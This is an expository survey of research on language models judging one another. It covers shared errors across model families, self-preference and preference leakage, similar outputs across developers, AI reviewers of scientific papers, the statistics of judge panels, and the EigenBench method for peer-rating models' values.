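Among 18 models from six families, Kuai and colleagues still found more shared mistakes than these estimates predicted. Judges also over-endorsed a model's answers more when their mistakes overlapped more with that model's. The correlations between over-endorsement and overlap were 0.51 and 0.52 for two measures of overlap on a separate set of MMLU-Pro questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on mathematics problems. Judges would also produce this result if they made the same errors as the models they judged, without favouring those models.

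The correction may also remove too much. If nearly every model has learned the same misconception from the same websites, the other models' mistakes will make that wrong answer look naturally tempting, and the method will count the overlap as chance. It can therefore miss mistakes that all the models share, even though it detects those that two models share with each other more than with the rest.

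Models that write alike also tend to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' replies together, which is greater when the replies have common patterns. After they allowed for length and the mix of characters, pairs with fewer common patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). A judge that merely likes familiar writing could therefore appear to favour models that share its mistakes.

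Strong recent models' errors still overlap substantially. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and reports an average correlation between two models' errors of 0.46 on a mix of tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. All 15 were wrong on about 3% of the questions in each set (16 of 480 and 6 of 200), while a standard statistical model that used only the average correlation predicted 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per developer. Because the counts are small, a few faulty questions could account for some of the gap.

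Using a judge from another family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, which depends only on accuracy. If both models accept 20% of false claims, this term is 4%. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total only to 8.2%.

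Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rates of shared errors were closer, at 8.9% and 9.8%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than those from the same family.

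### The same author with different judges

Favouritism might be easier to see on general requests, which often have no single right answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families answer 194 such prompts. Judges from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

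Awuni and colleagues first calculated how much more support each judge gave its own family than it gave other families. This measure, which was 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, mostly tracked how good each family's answers were (a correlation of 0.95). They then compared how each family's answers did with a judge from that family and with the other three judges, which controls for the quality of the answers. Qwen's and Yi's answers both did 7.6 points better with their own family's judge. The advantage was largest for Gemma, at 8.4 points, and smallest for Llama, at 3.4.

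Judges' preference for their own family's answers is closely connected to familiar wording. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They treat this result as descriptive, since it doesn't prove that predictability caused the judges' choices.

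Comparing judges on answers by the same model removes differences in quality, but not shared errors. If Qwen models share a false belief, a Qwen judge will favour a Qwen answer that expresses it more than a Yi judge will. Adjusting for human choices left the family effect almost unchanged, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the Qwen judge would still prefer the answer that people rejected. The verdicts also reversed in 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the analysis counted these pairs as ties.

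Judges don't always favour models similar to themselves. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares ordinary models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole stretch of text over several steps. Two of its six judges marked down answers from models of their own kind.

### When the judge has trained the author

Researchers can make one model resemble another by training it on the other's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of one small model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged these students in pairs. Since the students shared a starting model and prompts, any difference between them came from their teachers.

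Preference leakage is the extra credit a judge gives to a model trained on the judge's own answers, or on those of a related model. To measure it, Li and colleagues compared the win rate each student model got from its own teacher with its average win rate from the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and the rate from its teacher is 10 points, or 20%, higher. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

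| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are evenly matched overall, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. This is stronger evidence of affinity bias than a correlation would be, because the researchers produced the resemblance themselves.

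The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged to 8.9% with close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% with more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The effect also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the student's training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Many developers train on text from other companies' models, so some leakage is likely in ordinary peer evaluations.

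A student could inherit its teacher's mistakes as well as its style, so shared errors could again contribute to the bias. But these errors should matter most on questions with definite answers, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on subjects such as writing. When they had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic features but keep the content, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of judges and from 18.8% to 14.6% for another. Removing formatting had a similar effect. Style and formatting therefore seem to account for a good part of the bias.

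When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers.

Training students on a teacher's verdicts had much less effect than training them on its answers. When students learned which of two answers their teacher preferred, the leakage score was only 5.2%. The score should have been high if judges favoured their students mainly because the students had learned what the judges look for. The result fits better with judges favouring familiar text, although the two training methods may also have changed the students by different amounts.

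GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both favoured their own students when the other judge was Gemini, but they showed almost no difference when paired with each other. These near-zero scores may be the most informative evidence about shared preferences, because the leakage score can't detect a preference that both judges have. Perhaps the two models like the same kind of writing, or their students write so similarly that the choice of judge hardly matters. Having Llama 3.3 judge the students of GPT-4o and Gemini would help to show whether it shares GPT-4o's taste. If it favoured GPT-4o's student as strongly as GPT-4o does, two models from different developers would have a preference in common, though probably one for a style of writing.

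## Do models agree about ideas, stories and research papers?

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may prefer the same style of writing even though different companies made them. Open-ended requests are a good way to test for shared preferences like this because they have no single correct answer that would lead the judges to agree. But models also tend to write similar answers to these requests, which can make their judgments look more alike than their standards are.

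### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, more than half of them for creative content. The researchers picked 100 requests and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that make answers more random. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups. Time was a river in the larger group and a weaver in the smaller one.

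The researchers measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and two texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

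It is hard to judge whether these scores are high. Random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs respond to different requests, so their topics differ. Two people's descriptions of the same phone case would probably also score well above 0.2.

Another of the study's measures avoids this problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 answers that were most alike and counted how many models had written them. On average, they came from about eight models. All 50 could have come from a single model if each model gave distinctive answers, and they would have come from about 22 if the 25 models were interchangeable. Models from different developers therefore often write the same thing, but each still has its own patterns.

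Newer models may be less uniform. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The hypotheses from the 19 ordinary chat models clustered together, but those from the seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as varied as the scientists' own.

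Each of the 26 models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect was absent. Scientists rarely did so either (in 0.8% of papers), but in 90.6% of the cases where they did, no model made a similar proposal.

### Why similar answers raise agreement

Self-preference normally makes judges disagree, because each one favours its own writing. But if the models all write alike, judges that favour their own phrasing will also favour each other's.

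Suppose two judges score a collection of texts, half by people and half by models. Within each half, the judges' scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of one point. Now both judges add a bonus of b points to every model-written text. Across the whole collection, their scores correlate at

correlation = (b²/4) / (1 + b²/4)

A one-point bonus gives a correlation of 0.2, and a two-point bonus gives 0.5. The judges would seem to have similar standards, although they share only a preference for text by models. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for the human texts and the model texts. In this example, both correlations would be zero.

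Repetition also makes any measure of agreement less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because many comparisons can test the same preference. If 500 comparisons are all between a river metaphor and a weaver metaphor, two judges that prefer the river will agree 500 times, but they would disagree 500 times if one of them preferred the weaver.

Similar answers can also lower agreement between judges. When two answers are nearly identical, judges have little reason to prefer either, so their verdicts may be close to random.

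### Answers that people like equally

Jiang and colleagues also tested how judges handle answers that are different but equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from four judges and six reward models, and with how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. All three measures matched the human ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

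Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a correlation depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with the average human rating at 0.7. If researchers keep only a set of answers whose average ratings are half as spread out, the correlation falls to about 0.44, even if the judge's errors are no larger. Selecting answers that divide people has a similar effect, because a mix of high and low ratings gives an average near the middle of the scale. The result shows that judges are poor at ranking answers of nearly equal quality, but not that they are biased about them.

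Pairs of answers that divide people evenly could be a good test for shared preferences. If 13 of 25 people choose one answer and 12 choose the other, model judges are unlikely to agree because of quality. If judges from different developers nearly all chose the same answer, they would probably share a taste that people as a group don't have.

### Hypotheses by models and by scientists

Bao and colleagues compared judges' assessments with those of scientists who knew the subject well. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate models' hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. Each scientist rated five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and reported how willing they were to pursue each one. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

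Three AI judges then scored the ideas using the same instructions and nine-point scale. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' scores above 0.35 on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

Some of the mismatch may come from differences between scientists. If the ratings of two equally qualified scientists had a correlation of only 0.5, a judge whose ratings matched the field's average opinion would still have a correlation of only 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either scientist.

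But a model could learn patterns in the scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B on them. In biology, it was right 69% of the time about which of two hypotheses a scientist found more novel. The best ready-made reward model was right 49% of the time across all fields, no better than guessing.

Two of the judges also rated the hypotheses that the scientists themselves had proposed in their papers. Both found the models' hypotheses more novel:

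| Judge | Novelty of models' hypotheses | Novelty of scientists' hypotheses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.30 | 6.20 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.67 | 4.36 | 2.31 |

Bao and colleagues point out that no expert ratings in their study support this difference. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so their ratings can't contradict it either. If a scientist's idea was in a judge's training data, the judge could fairly rate it as less new. To reduce this risk, the researchers left out papers from arXiv, a preprint site that is common in training data.

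The two judges come from different developers, so this may be an example of a shared preference. It would also affect any measure of their agreement. If a collection had equal numbers of human and model hypotheses, and the judges' novelty scores otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, these two differences alone would make the scores correlate at about 0.36. Bao and colleagues warn that agreement between a judge and the model it evaluates may reflect "shared priors instead of shared standards", meaning that both may expect the same things because they learned from similar texts.

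### Judges that match the experts

In two studies from late 2026, model judges agreed much more closely with human experts. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities, including importance and novelty. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's at 0.43.

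*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with two experts on 50 research proposals. The experts correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

The *IdeaScientist* comparison gives the judges an advantage, because the average of two experts is a less noisy target than one expert. If any two experts correlate at r, a third expert would correlate with the average of the first two at

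r / √((1 + r) / 2)

With r = 0.56, this is 0.63. The best judges were therefore somewhat worse than another expert would have been, but not by much.

These judges may have done better than the ones Bao and colleagues tested because GPT-6 Astra is a newer and stronger model, because the ideas were about AI instead of biology or medicine, or because full proposals give a judge more information than single hypotheses.

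The results are also compatible because models wrote all the proposals in *InsightPro* and *IdeaScientist*. If a judge added two points to every proposal's score, its correlation with the experts would not change. A judge can therefore rank models' ideas much as experts do and still overrate all of them compared with human ideas. GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas in *InsightPro*, so the comparison couldn't show whether it favoured its own work.

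*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, by Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, found even higher agreement between judges. The researchers asked four models for uses of a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. One prompt asked for common uses and another for creative ones. A third gave detailed advice on being creative, followed by reproaches such as "Is this the best you can do?" The same models then judged all 300 uses, including their own. Average correlations between models ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 across several ways of scoring and ranking, and the researchers found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

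But these correlations are weak evidence of shared taste, because the uses differed so much. For a cotton swab, the judges compared "Apply makeup" with "Miniature swab mop for dollhouses". Al Rabeyah and colleagues also averaged the scores in groups of five uses with the same author and type of prompt, which left 12 averages per object, four for each type of prompt.

If two judges always put the three types in the right order but arranged the four averages within each type at random, their rankings would correlate at about 0.90, which is higher than the reported figures. The actual judges may therefore have shared no opinion about which of two equally inventive uses was better.

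The researchers also report that the judges were accurate, citing correlations mostly above 0.77 with a reference ranking. However, that ranking was the intended order of the prompts rather than a set of human ratings.

### Hidden answers and matters of taste

Many tasks that seem to require taste have a hidden correct answer. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a model sees the problem that a published paper solved and tries to work out the solution by asking up to 100 yes/no questions. Every ten questions, the model writes down its best guess. Three judges, which can see the real solution, rate how much of it the guess has recovered.

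The judges' ratings correlated at 0.85 to 0.88. Human annotators also compared 498 pairs of guesses and agreed closely with one another (a chance-adjusted score of 0.83). The judges' verdict matched the human majority in 91.2% of pairs. This agreement is high, but the judges only had to compare two texts for similarity, not decide whether the idea was any good.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much agreement between models depends on the task. Researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then used a description of each planted error to check whether the review had caught it. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93.

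In a second task, the judges decided whether complaints about papers without planted errors described real problems, and they had no list of correct answers. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Gemini 3.1 Pro had replaced Gemini 3 Flash, but the other two judges were the same in both tasks, so the fall must be mainly due to the task.

High agreement on a task with a hidden answer is therefore evidence of accuracy, the first of the four claims. A shared preference is more likely to show up on the second kind of task, where agreement is lower and harder to explain.

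Gao and colleagues also found that models can recognise good questions that they can't come up with themselves. In one version of the game, four models each suggested a question, and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the average score was between 5.19 and 5.34 out of 10 whichever model chose, and the weaker models scored over a point higher than they had alone.

All the choosers tended to favour their own questions and those from GPT-5.4, the strongest player. GPT-OSS-120B chose GPT-5.4's question 34% of the time and its own 30%, while random choice would give 25% each. The models probably favoured GPT-5.4's questions for their quality, since those questions helped them win. This shared preference also means that models can agree about which ideas are best even when they would write different ones.

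### Models as reviewers of research papers

Reviewing a paper combines both kinds of task, because whether a proof contains an error has a definite answer, while reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a result is important. Human reviewers disagree a lot. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that each time, about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

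By this standard, individual models do well. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.25 between one human reviewer's rating of each paper and the average of two other reviewers' ratings. For twenty models rated against the same average, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.53, with a median of 0.35, and sixteen models did better than the human reviewer. Models' written reviews have improved too. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had considered those human reviews unusually good.

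Some measures of agreement can make a judge that gives only middling scores look better than it is. *Style over Substance?* (2026) puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and defines alignment as 1 minus the distance between two scores. On 504 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's alignment with human reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 between humans. But if all the papers' average ratings were between 0.4 and 0.6, a judge that gave every paper 0.5 would have an alignment of at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores also helped to predict which papers the conference accepted, which identical scores could not do.

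Models often disagree about papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for only 7% to 17%.

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found similar differences when four models reviewed 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. The models also differed in how often they noticed a planted flaw, from 17.0% to 60.5%.

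Differences in strictness alone don't lower a rank correlation, so the lowest correlations in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* show that some models also disagree about which papers are better. These results are evidence against a single standard shared by all models.

### Shared errors on a review panel

Language models can disagree about many papers and still share more mistakes than human reviewers do. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

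This study counts a model's departure from human judgments as an error, because nobody has an independent record of each paper's merit. If the models all valued something that human reviewers didn't, the resulting disagreements would also count as correlated errors. The result therefore fits either a shared weakness or a shared preference.

Even with all eight reviews combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. One reason could be that models focus on different parts of a paper than humans do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that more than half of the weaknesses in models' reviews concerned the appendix, compared with less than 10% in human reviews. The human and AI reviews covered papers from different years, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

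The models may also find real problems that people overlook, since human reviewers raised almost no concerns about anything after page 30. Counting the human reviewers' concerns that the models missed does not capture these finds.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but didn't match human ratings any better.

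In a separate test, nine models each acted as the final decision-maker on conference papers. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

Independent mistakes would almost never produce this result. If each model independently contradicted the conference on 30% of papers, all nine would do so on only about 2 papers in 100,000. Some of the unanimous contradictions may be cases where the conference made an unusual decision, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. The conferences based their decisions on the human reviews, so models that read those reviews had a better chance of reaching the same decisions. The higher rate with AI reviews therefore doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse.

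### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

The formula for effective votes, which gave 2.2 for a panel of nine judges, follows from how errors behave in an average. Suppose each rating is a paper's true quality plus an error. All the errors have variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at r. The error in the average of n ratings then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent raters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent raters that would be as precise as the panel:

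effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For eight judges with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5. The table gives it for other panels.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 4 judges | 8 judges | Limit as judges are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
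| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of a panel of judges scoring 20 models for a leaderboard. The winner's score tends to be too high, because winning takes some luck as well as quality. Adding judges reduces this overestimate, but can't remove the part caused by errors the judges share.

The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their ratings. Ratings also correlate because the judges can all see that some papers are better than others, so using that correlation would understate how useful a panel of good judges is. The formula also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, so it can't show whether one excellent judge would be better than the whole panel.

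Wei and colleagues compared their panel of eight models with real human reviewers, whose errors also overlap, rather than with hypothetical independent ones. They found that the panel did as well at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 of these reviewers.

Suppose that individual models and people are equally accurate, and that errors correlate at 0.4 between models and at 0.1 between people. The average of the eight models' ratings then has an error variance of 0.475σ². An average of 2.4 human reviewers' ratings would have the same variance, since (1 + 1.4 × 0.1) / 2.4 is also 0.475. The formula for independent raters gives only 2.1 reviewers because it assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated.

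Wei and colleagues tried six ways to make the panel more independent, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None of these both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Adding a human reviewer could help much more than adding another model. In the example with correlations of 0.4 and 0.1, a ninth model would reduce the panel's error variance by less than 2%. A human reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the models' errors would reduce it by about a third, if given about a third of the weight in the final score.

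## Can models measure one another's values by judging behaviour?

Researchers have also asked judges which of two answers is kinder, rather than which is better. Kindness has no answer key, and sensible people can disagree about whether a reply is kind or merely flattering. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) therefore had a group of models judge one another's behaviour and combined the verdicts into one score per model. Their method resembles Peer Rank, but the judges follow a written set of values, and the method estimates how each judge interprets it. It comes closest of the peer-evaluation methods to measuring values, because the models being judged answer without knowing which values the judges will look for.

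### From a scenario to a verdict

Chang and colleagues call the written set of values a constitution. They tested three, on universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (the view that nature has value apart from its use to people). One of the kindness constitution's eight criteria is to prefer the answer that considers everyone it might affect.

Each verdict takes four steps:

1. Two models answer the same question, usually one from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They don't see the constitution and don't know that anyone will judge them.
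2. A judge sees the constitution but not the authors' names. It writes a reflection on each answer separately.
3. The judge rereads both answers with its reflections and, for each criterion, picks one answer or declares a tie.
4. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order. If it now picks the other answer, both verdicts become ties.

In an example Chang and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, two models were asked how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse. Grok 4 answered that extinction isn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, as the judge, chose Grok's answer because it showed more goodwill.

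The separate reflections made most judges more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku picked whichever answer came second on 40% of pairs without them and 26% with them. GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for the first answer fell from 42% of pairs to 24%, but GPT-4o Mini's rose from 9% to 13%. About a fifth of the verdicts still changed with the order of the answers, which is why the last step is necessary.

### From verdicts to trust

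Chang and colleagues then fit a statistical model that gives each author and each judge a vector (a list of numbers). The author's vector, v, describes its behaviour, and the judge's vector, u, describes how much weight the judge gives each aspect of behaviour.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, which researchers have interpreted as practical help and gentle tone because the method doesn't name its dimensions. Author A has the vector (2, 1) and author B has (1, 2). A judge with the vector (1, 0.5) gives more weight to practical help. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives u·v, which is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for A and 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for B. A judge with the vector (0.5, 1) would reverse the scores and lean towards B.

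The chances of the three possible verdicts are proportional to

A is better: e^(u·v_A)

B is better: e^(u·v_B)

tie: λ × e^((u·v_A + u·v_B) / 2)

where λ measures how readily the judge declares a tie. If λ is 1, the first judge prefers A 42% of the time, prefers B 25% of the time and declares a tie 33% of the time. A computer searches for the values of u, v and λ that make the real verdicts most likely. The calculation treats all verdicts as independent, although a judge's eight verdicts on the same pair of answers are probably related. The data therefore contain less information than the number of verdicts suggests.

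A judge's trust in an author is the fitted model's probability that the judge would pick that author's answer as the best in the group, with ties split equally. In the two-author example, the judge's trust is 0.42 + 0.33 / 2 = 0.58 in A and 0.42 in B.

### A trust matrix with three models

The trust values form a matrix with one row per judge, and each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented one:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
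|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

EigenBench combines the rows with EigenTrust, which gives more weight to judges that have higher scores themselves:

score of a model = sum over judges of (judge's score × judge's trust in the model)

Scores appear on both sides of this equation, so a computer starts with equal scores of 1/3 and applies the formula repeatedly. The scores become 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233 after one round and 0.443, 0.333 and 0.223 after two, and they settle at 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. Another round leaves them unchanged. For example, A's new score is 0.444 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.4 + 0.222 × 0.4 = 0.444. This final list of scores is called the leading eigenvector of the matrix.

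Chang and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation, in which the models take turns as judge and each judge picks the model whose answer it prefers as the next judge. A model's score is the share of the time it would spend as judge.

Every model in the table trusts itself 0.1 more than the other two trust it. Subtracting this extra trust leaves 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in every row. Dividing these by 0.9, so that each row adds up to 1 again, gives 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222, the same as the original scores. Equal self-preference therefore does not affect the result in this example.

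Unequal self-preference changes the final scores. Suppose C's extra self-trust is 0.4 instead of 0.1, and C divides the rest of its trust as before. Its row becomes 0.267, 0.2 and 0.533, and the final scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. C now ties with B, although the other two judges' rows haven't changed. If p is the score a model would get without any extra self-trust and s is its extra self-trust, then its final score is proportional to p / (1 − s). Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't solve this problem, because many judges still favour their own answers, some much more than others.

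To make the scores easier to read, Chang and colleagues convert them into Elo ratings:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(number of models × score)

In the original example, A, B and C get 1550, 1500 and 1430.

EigenTrust weights judges on the assumption that a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less so for some other traits, since a plain-spoken model may not be better at judging plain speech. The assumption matters less in EigenBench than in Peer Rank, which gave the lowest-ranked judge no vote, because the most trusted judge in EigenBench's main test of kindness had only about twice the weight of the least trusted one.

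### Peer scores and self-ratings

That test used eight models from 2025 and about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. The models also rated themselves from 1 to 7 on each criterion. In the table, the first number is the EigenBench rating and the second is the average self-rating.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 / 7.00 | 1505 / 5.80 | 1530 / 5.25 |
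| Qwen 3 | 1538 / 7.00 | 1452 / 6.30 | 1526 / 6.58 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 / 6.13 | 1520 / 4.80 | 1482 / 5.25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 / 6.88 | 1439 / 6.60 | 1603 / 7.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 / 6.50 | 1505 / 6.60 | 1450 / 6.67 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 / 7.00 | 1529 / 6.67 | 1426 / 6.33 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 / 6.25 | 1516 / 6.00 | 1435 / 6.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 / 6.50 | 1514 / 6.10 | 1472 / 6.17 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kindness score converts back to a trust score of 16.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick's to 8.6%. Eight equally kind models would each get 12.5%, so the differences are real but moderate.

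The ratings don't just measure general ability. Kimi K2 came first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, while Grok 4 did the opposite. If the judges had rewarded only ability, the order would have been similar on all three constitutions. Judges in this set-up can detect ability when asked to, though. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, EigenBench put 93 of 105 pairs of models in the right order without using the answer key.

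Self-ratings predicted peer scores poorly. The rank correlation was about 0.41 for kindness, −0.16 for conservatism and −0.04 for deep ecology. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest or joint lowest rating on all three constitutions, but its peers ranked it third for kindness and second for conservatism. Claude may just use the scale more strictly. An earlier version of the paper, with five models, reported that the self-ratings for conservatism were in exactly the reverse order of the peer scores. That didn't hold with eight models, because Grok 4 came first on both.

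Neither measure alone shows which one is right, so Chang and colleagues compared the judges with seven people, some of whom had co-written the paper. Each person judged answers to about 50 questions using the kindness criteria. The researchers measured the distance between two judges by summing the differences in their trust in each of the eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models match people about as well as people match one another.

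The figure for people is too low, however, because the published formula includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two people is about 0.37. The model judges were therefore closer to the people than the people were to one another. That doesn't make the models better judges of kindness, because each person gave only about 400 verdicts, so chance errors probably pushed their estimates apart. The sample of seven people was also small and included the researchers.

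### Do the scores hold in other situations?

A value, as defined here, should guide a model's conduct across situations. The earlier version of the paper tested this by measuring the kindness of five models with two more sets of questions, one from people's conversations with an AI assistant and the other made up of moral dilemmas written by a language model.

| Model | Reddit questions | Assistant conversations | Moral dilemmas |
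|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Gemini came first each time. Grok 4 was fourth on the Reddit questions but almost level with Gemini on the assistant conversations, where Claude 4 Sonnet lost 70 points. A kindness score from one kind of question may therefore not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere, at least for some models.

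The same version also reports a test of whether models follow their own developers' principles. Two Claude models and two GPT models judged one another using criteria from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then criteria from OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on both, by 16 points on Anthropic's principles and by 75 on OpenAI's, which presumably weren't part of its training.

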